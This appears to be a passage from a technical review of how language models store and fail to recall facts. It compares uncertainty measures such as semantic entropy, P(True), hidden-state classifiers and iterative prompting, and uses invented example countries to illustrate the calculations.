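Wikipedia is also a favourable source because developers are likely to include it in training data. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could study small models too. Even the least-viewed pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an encyclopedia article. The 95% to 98% range therefore can't be extended to private birthdays, minor legal cases or a company's internal documents. Failing a short question is still poor evidence that a model has not stored the answer, and that finding applies more widely.

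### The first token of the answer

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model has stored an answer but doesn't produce it, the failure often occurs at the very start. The study measured the entropy at each token of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the first token and dropped sharply afterwards. A drop is expected, since few continuations are plausible once an answer begins with "New Carrow". But first-token entropy alone separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. Across 16 open models, the AUROC of first-token entropy was between about 0.6 and 0.85 on English questions.

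They then gave each model the first token of the right answer and let it complete the rest with greedy decoding. For the Tavorian capital, the model would receive "New" and have to add "Carrow Bay" itself. They excluded single-token answers because the first token would give away the whole answer. Supplying the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made accuracy worse, so the improvement depended on the token being correct.

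The cue worked best when the right token already ranked near the top of the model's choices. It corrected about two thirds of errors when that token ranked second to fifth, and fewer than a third when it ranked below the top thousand. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined.

A first token also helps a model that is guessing. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might well guess Paris after hearing that it starts with "P". So Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They compared first tokens that the model had given about equal probability, and used only questions for which the correct one was not among the model's leading candidates. If the first token only supplied information, the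 model should continue with equal confidence from either one.

The four models tested continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A model would score in this range if it recognised the right start in 20% to 33% of the questions and guessed on the rest. The control supports the idea that models recognise some starts they don't produce, but it also means that cueing corrects some errors by making the answer easier to guess. The share of errors corrected by the cue therefore doesn't directly measure how many of the missing answers were stored.

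Models also have trouble finding the right start to an answer on their own. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and score the resulting answers, two thirds of the questions had a right answer among the candidates. But the model was usually still more confident in the wrong answer it had first preferred. Its confidence can be higher for a right start than for an arbitrary wrong one, yet no higher than for its own first choice.

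### How reasoning brings facts out

Reasoning before answering can raise the probability of a stored fact without anyone supplying part of the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. These models also became more consistently right, so reasoning did more than produce a wider variety of guesses. In the Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason and were only prompted to think step by step, reasoning mostly made the answers more varied.

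Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied why reasoning helps with questions that need no deduction. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with reasoning switched on or off. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. With a large k, this measure can reveal changes in very small probabilities.

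Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, nearly doubling it in some cases, and the gain often grew with k. About 90% of the questions in one set needed only one fact, and questions labelled complex did not benefit more than simple ones. The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly helped with recall.

Some of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. One copy of the sentence helped less than many. The network can apparently use the additional steps to refine its answer whatever the words are, although very long filler lowered performance again.

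The content of the reasoning helped too. Without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. It then answered correctly. Across both question sets, supplying extracted facts helped much more than filler of similar length and recovered most of the improvement in pass@k. The researchers call this effect factual priming, because recalling related facts makes the target easier to recall.

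The model can also get these intermediate facts wrong. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions explain much of that difference, because they lead to errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared reasoning samples for the same question.

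Models don't automatically reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found this in tests with and without an instruction to think step by step, and showed that reinforcement learning can teach models to recall more. So a model may still know a fact even if it fails to answer correctly with reasoning switched on.

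### Stored facts with the label "Unknown"

These results make the label Unknown in the fine-tuning studies less reliable. SliCK labels a fact Unknown after 170 failed attempts without reasoning, but *Inside-Out* found signs that models had stored some facts even after 1,000 failed attempts. If the same share applied to the fine-tuning studies, the base model could rank the correct answer first for about one in six Unknown facts. This estimate is rough because *Inside-Out* tested different models, and they were chat models rather than base models.

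Exact matching also misses correct answers that are worded differently. In *Inside-Out*, it would have recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers that the grading model accepted. SliCK's solved examples probably make a model's wording more uniform, so exact matching should miss fewer answers there, but the model may still have stated some of the facts labelled Unknown in an unexpected form.

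The high rate of recall failure in WikiProfile doesn't mean that SliCK would label as many facts Unknown. A model that answers correctly in three of eight attempts fails Calderon and colleagues' test, but SliCK would almost certainly label the same fact Known. Many of the recall failures would therefore fall into SliCK's MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown categories, so the two studies' figures can't simply be added together.

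Fine-tuning on Unknown facts does harm whether or not the model has stored them, because researchers measured the harm on other questions. Schulman's explanation of this harm requires that the model lacks the fact. If the fact is stored but almost never produced, the same training might instead make it easier to retrieve. Li and colleagues' *Gradual Learning* experiments are consistent with this, since some facts labelled Unknown became answerable after training on others. The existing experiments mix missing facts with stored ones, so they establish that training on facts a model doesn't produce can cause errors, but not that the facts have to be new to the model.

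### Are rare facts missing or hard to recall?

The finding that models encode 95% to 98% of the facts in the WikiProfile benchmark is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate, which is based on facts that appear once in the training text. WikiProfile contains facts that were probably in the training data, while the minimum comes from facts that were not. Neither cues nor reasoning can recover an arbitrary birthday the model never saw. Failures to recall encoded facts add to the errors the theory predicts.

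They may also explain why models make errors about facts that appeared several times in the training data, which the singleton rate does not explain. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning, and the last column is the product of the other two.

| Pages | Encoded | Recalled, of those encoded | Recalled, of all facts |
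|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 99.5% | 84.6% | 84% |
| Least viewed | 94.5% | 63.3% | 60% |

If the model had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, it would have recalled about 63% of them instead of 60%. Most of the 24-point difference therefore comes from recall. The pattern held for all the frontier models, although popularity was measured by page views, which reflect readers' interest rather than how often a fact appeared in training. For the smaller Gemma3-4B, the difference in encoding was much larger, so the older view that rare facts are often missing may still be right for small models.

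The more general theorem about judging answers applies equally to facts a model hasn't stored and facts it has stored but can't reach, because the theorem depends only on output probabilities. If the model answers directly, the user also gets the same wrong answer in both cases. The distinction matters for fixing the error, because reasoning can sometimes recover a stored fact, while an absent one has to come from new training data or a search.

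## Which measures separate missing knowledge from noise and diversity?

A single output distribution can't show why an answer has low probability, so researchers sample more answers and compare their meanings, ask the model to judge an answer, read the model's internal activations, or put an answer in the prompt and see how the output probabilities change. Each approach can rule out some harmless causes of low probability.

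### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which removes the effect of varied wording in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Given the question, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy over groups instead of strings.

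semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) ln P(group)

A smaller language model trained to recognise entailment groups the answers. If a provider hides the output probabilities, P(group) can be the share of samples in that group. The table uses this version for ten sampled answers about the capital of Tavoria. The logarithms are natural, so 1 bit equals 0.69 nats.

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over strings | Semantic entropy |
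|---|---|---|
| Ten wordings of "New Carrow Bay" | 2.30 | 0 |
| Five towns, each given twice in the same words | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| "New Carrow Bay" nine times in the same words, and one stray town | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ten wordings of "Port Alder", which is wrong | 2.30 | 0 |

Ten wordings of one answer form a single group with a probability of 1, so the entropy is −ln 1 = 0. Five towns given twice each form five groups with a probability of 0.2, so the entropy is −5 × 0.2 × ln 0.2 = ln 5, or 1.61. Entropy over strings is wrongly higher for the model that always names the same town in different words. One stray sample adds little entropy, so it would stay below a threshold of 0.5, for example. However, the entropy is also 0 when all ten wordings give the same wrong answer.

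Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models from 2022. On TriviaQA, the largest model averaged 1.9 different answers in ten samples when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, but counting the different answers reached 0.79. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage in its prompt, with 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for counting.

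Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the method and tested six chat models on five sets of questions, asking for answers in full sentences. They aimed to detect confabulations, their term for false answers that change with the random seed. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings.

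The result depends on how well the method groups answers. For example, when Llama 2 70B was asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method counted these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

### Do cheaper measures do as well?

Generating and comparing ten samples takes far more computation than generating one answer. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared 16 uncertainty measures on four open models and GPT-4.1. They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which tracks how accuracy improves when a program discards the most uncertain answers first. The ratio is 0 if this works no better than discarding answers at random and 1 if every wrong answer is discarded before any right one.

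On 539 clear questions with a single right answer, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, scored 0.589. Two measures that don't group answers scored about the same, with 0.580 for the probability of one answer and 0.593 for the average entropy of its tokens. Semantic density, which combines probabilities with similarity of meaning, scored highest, at 0.644.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy also beat several measures that need only one pass through the model, on both TriviaQA and a set of biomedical questions. All the measures did much worse on a separate set of medical questions.

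Grouping answers by meaning can help only if their wording varies, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues used full-sentence answers, whose wording can vary a lot. But sentences can also agree in part, and semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that semantic entropy becomes less effective on longer one-sentence answers for this reason, and that a measure based on the similarity between each pair of answers works better.

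A good AUROC also doesn't prove that a measure responds to missing knowledge, because answer length alone can score above chance. A new measure therefore has to beat length as well as chance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tested 46 measures, including the number of tokens in the answer. Length had an AUROC of 0.69 on answers based on supplied documents and 0.70 on questions about things that don't exist. Perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, scored only 0.44 and 0.43 on the same tasks. On short factual questions, perplexity scored slightly higher than length (0.64 against 0.61).

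### Asking the model, or reading its activations

P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, could in principle rule out more causes of low output probability than semantic entropy can. A model that knows all 20 towns in Tavoria may give each a probability of 0.05 when asked to name one, but it could still give each a P(True) of 0.95. The number of ways to word an answer shouldn't matter either, because the model judges the claim instead of producing one exact string.

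Farquhar and colleagues used a version of P(True) in which they showed the model the sampled answers, followed by the most probable one, and asked whether that answer was true. They included up to 20 solved examples in the prompt. P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve with model size. In a test on GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people, P(True) did slightly better than semantic entropy once the most doubtful 20% of claims were discarded.

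Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, before seeing any proposed answer. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text or a hint, as it should. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

A classifier trained on the model's hidden states can also predict whether the model's answer will be right, with less computation. Farquhar and colleagues trained one that had an AUROC of 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from another dataset. They used only 400 training questions per dataset, so a larger set might have helped. The classifier in *Inside-Out* was trained on 2,000, though for a different task.

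A hidden-state classifier can also learn to predict semantic entropy. The Decoder's *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations* describes these semantic entropy probes, which don't require sampling multiple answers once trained. At best, such a probe reproduces semantic entropy, so it also fails to detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

### Putting an answer in the prompt

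*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes iterative prompting, which tests whether a model's next answer depends on answers already in its prompt. The earlier example of two coins, one hidden under a cup and one to be tossed tomorrow, shows the reasoning. If someone reports that the hidden coin shows heads, the probability that it does should rise sharply, but a report that some other fair coin landed heads should leave tomorrow's toss at 0.5. Likewise, when a model lacks a fact, an answer in the prompt is evidence about that fact. But when a question has many valid answers, knowing which one a person chose is little help in predicting the next person's choice.

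Suppose a model gives New Carrow Bay and Port Alder a probability of 0.5 each as the capital of Tavoria. When the prompt offers either town as an answer, that town's probability rises to 0.9. One can measure this dependence as mutual information, the average reduction in entropy:

entropy without the hint − entropy with the hint = 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37

Now suppose a user asks the model to name any town, and it gives the same two towns a probability of 0.5 each, regardless of any hint in the prompt. The entropy without a hint is again 0.69, but the mutual information is 0. Adding a hint therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same original distribution.

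This method works only if the model responds to hints the way a well-informed reader would. A model might copy any answer it sees, even when it has learned the correct one, or avoid naming a town that the prompt has already mentioned. It may also ignore the hint because it assigns high probability to a wrong answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's assumptions as unrealistic and cites research on how models behave when a prompt contradicts what they have learned.

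### Which uncertain tokens were knowable?

Outside quizzes, it is often unclear whether a text has only one right continuation. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one, while "Vänern is" has many. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model to tell such cases apart. If a small model is uncertain about the next token and the large one is nearly certain, the paper treats the small model's uncertainty as epistemic, since the token is evidently knowable. If both are uncertain, it treats the small model's uncertainty as roughly aleatoric.

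They ran Llama models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles that neither had seen in training. They trained a linear classifier to predict the label from the small model's activations alone. A small model's entropy tends to rise and fall with a large one's, so they compared only tokens for which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They also balanced the preceding tokens, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by learning, for example, that almost anything can follow a full stop.

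The classifier had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the best threshold on the small model's entropy. Although it was trained only on Wikipedia text, it still reached 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on posts from question-and-answer sites. A classifier for the smaller Pythia models transferred less well and fell from 0.87 to 0.67 on code. These classifiers may transfer better than Farquhar and colleagues' did because the balancing removed many shortcuts that hold for only one kind of text.

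The high scores also come from an easier version of the task, which left out tokens the large model was moderately certain about. With those tokens included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

A more basic problem is that the method mislabels uncertainty when both models lack a fact. If neither has learned a stranger's birthday, both spread their probability over many dates, and the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric even though the birthday has one right answer. The classifier therefore learns the wrong label for the kind of rare fact on which models hallucinate most. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models also have gaps in their knowledge.

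They also tried a method that needs no larger model and, like iterative prompting, depends on copying. They gave the small model a text followed by one of its own candidate tokens, then a marker for the start of a new document, then the text again. They expected the model to copy the candidate if it lacked knowledge. They repeated this for each of the most probable candidates and recorded the lowest resulting entropy.

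A toy experiment showed that a network can learn to copy answers from its prompt selectively. A small model was trained on coded questions whose first digit showed whether the answer was fixed or redrawn at random each time. After training, including an answer in the prompt changed the model's prediction for fixed-answer questions, whether that answer was right or wrong, but had no effect for questions with random answers.

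The effect was much weaker in real models. With Llama 7B as the small model and the 30-billion-parameter version supplying the labels, AUROC was 0.71, against 0.56 for the small model's entropy. With the 30- and 65-billion-parameter models in those roles, AUROC was 0.61, and in Pythia the method did no better than entropy. Without the document marker, the method performed close to chance. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that the marker makes the hint look like independent evidence from another document.

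### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of these measures use questions with one right answer, and Tomov and colleagues proved why entropy works there. If the model spreads its probability evenly over five answers, the right one can't have more than 0.2. High entropy always means the right answer has a low probability, and low entropy usually means it has a high probability, provided the model's average loss is small. Neither conclusion holds when several answers are valid, because the true distribution may be as spread out as the model's.

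This also explains why papers describe semantic entropy differently. Farquhar and colleagues write that it detects errors caused by missing knowledge, although they don't try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes it as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty because it is the entropy of a single model's predictions. On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy can still indicate missing knowledge.

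To test the measures on other questions, Tomov and colleagues estimated how often each valid answer should occur by counting statements in Wikipedia. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, the counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives frequencies of 0.67 and 0.33. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these frequencies and the model's probabilities. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified which of two questions had higher epistemic uncertainty, as a range over six models. Random guessing would score 0.5.

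| Measure | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA (several answers) | AmbigQA (several answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small neural network reading the activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

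Iterative prompting did little better than the rest, even though Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues designed it for this situation.

But these results depend on a questionable definition of missing knowledge. Suppose a model has learned both princesses' names but gives Elsa a probability of 0.99 and Anna 0.01. Its divergence from the Wikipedia frequencies is 0.89. Another model puts half its probability on wrong names and splits the rest between Elsa and Anna in the same proportion as Wikipedia. Its divergence is only 0.69, so by this definition it is missing less knowledge. The definition may therefore explain part of the near-random performance. It could also help explain why Tomov and colleagues found that low entropy went with more epistemic uncertainty on the most ambiguous questions.

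Goloburda and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting any valid answer. They wrote three versions of each question. One had a single answer, one had several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and one was unclear because it left out essential information. For the unclear version, only a request for clarification counted as correct. The table gives their rejection scores, averaged over five models.

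| Measure | One answer | Several answers | One-answer and unclear questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All the measures got worse but remained well above chance. This suggests that having several valid answers weakens these measures without making them useless, at least for predicting whether an answer is acceptable.

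A model looks too uncertain when a question has several valid answers, but too certain when the question is unclear. The models hardly ever asked what an unclear question meant. They chose one reading and answered consistently, so they looked more certain than they did on clear questions they got wrong. A program can detect this by listing the possible readings and checking whether the model's answer changes between them. Tomov and colleagues mention such methods, but these don't help when a clear question has several answers.

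Stated confidence should work on questions with several valid answers for the same reason as P(True), but its average score fell the most. It held up in GPT-4.1 but collapsed in Llama 3.3 70B, so self-assessment may work only in some models. Neither study tested P(True) on such questions, and Goloburda and colleagues left out reasoning models.

### Errors that don't vary

Measures based on agreement can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model gives Port Alder a probability of 0.95, there is about a 60% chance that all ten samples name it, which would make the semantic entropy 0. Farquhar acknowledges this limit of semantic entropy in a University of Oxford announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

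*The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that consistent errors form a distinct group that differs from model to model. They were harder to detect both from agreement between samples and from a signal within a single generation. Simhi and colleagues found confident errors about known facts, so the problem isn't limited to falsehoods in the training data. A hidden-state classifier doesn't rely on disagreement between samples, so it can in principle catch a consistent error, but only if its training examples resemble the new question.

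All these measures also fail to show whether the model has stored the fact. When a question has one right answer, Tomov and colleagues' epistemic uncertainty equals −ln P(right answer). By that measure, Gemma 2 9B was missing the fact that Volvo Buses made the B58, although its activations suggest that it had stored it.

In the table, a measure rules out a cause if a warning from it means that the cause alone doesn't explain the low probability, assuming the measure works as intended.

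| Measure | What it needs | Cause it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | About ten samples and a model that recognises entailment | Varied wording, and a small amount of sampling noise |
| P(True) | A proposed answer, and usually some solved examples | Varied wording and, in theory, several valid answers |
| P(IK) or a hidden-state error classifier | Graded answers for training and access to the model's parameters or activations | Varied wording, and several valid answers if the grading accepts them all |
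| Iterative prompting | Repeated prompts that contain earlier answers | Several valid answers, in theory |
| Knowable-token classifier | Activations, and a larger model to label the training text | An open choice of continuation |
| Copying test for single tokens | Repeated prompts and token probabilities | An open choice of continuation, but only weakly |
| Comparing readings of the question | A model that writes out the possible readings | An unclear question |
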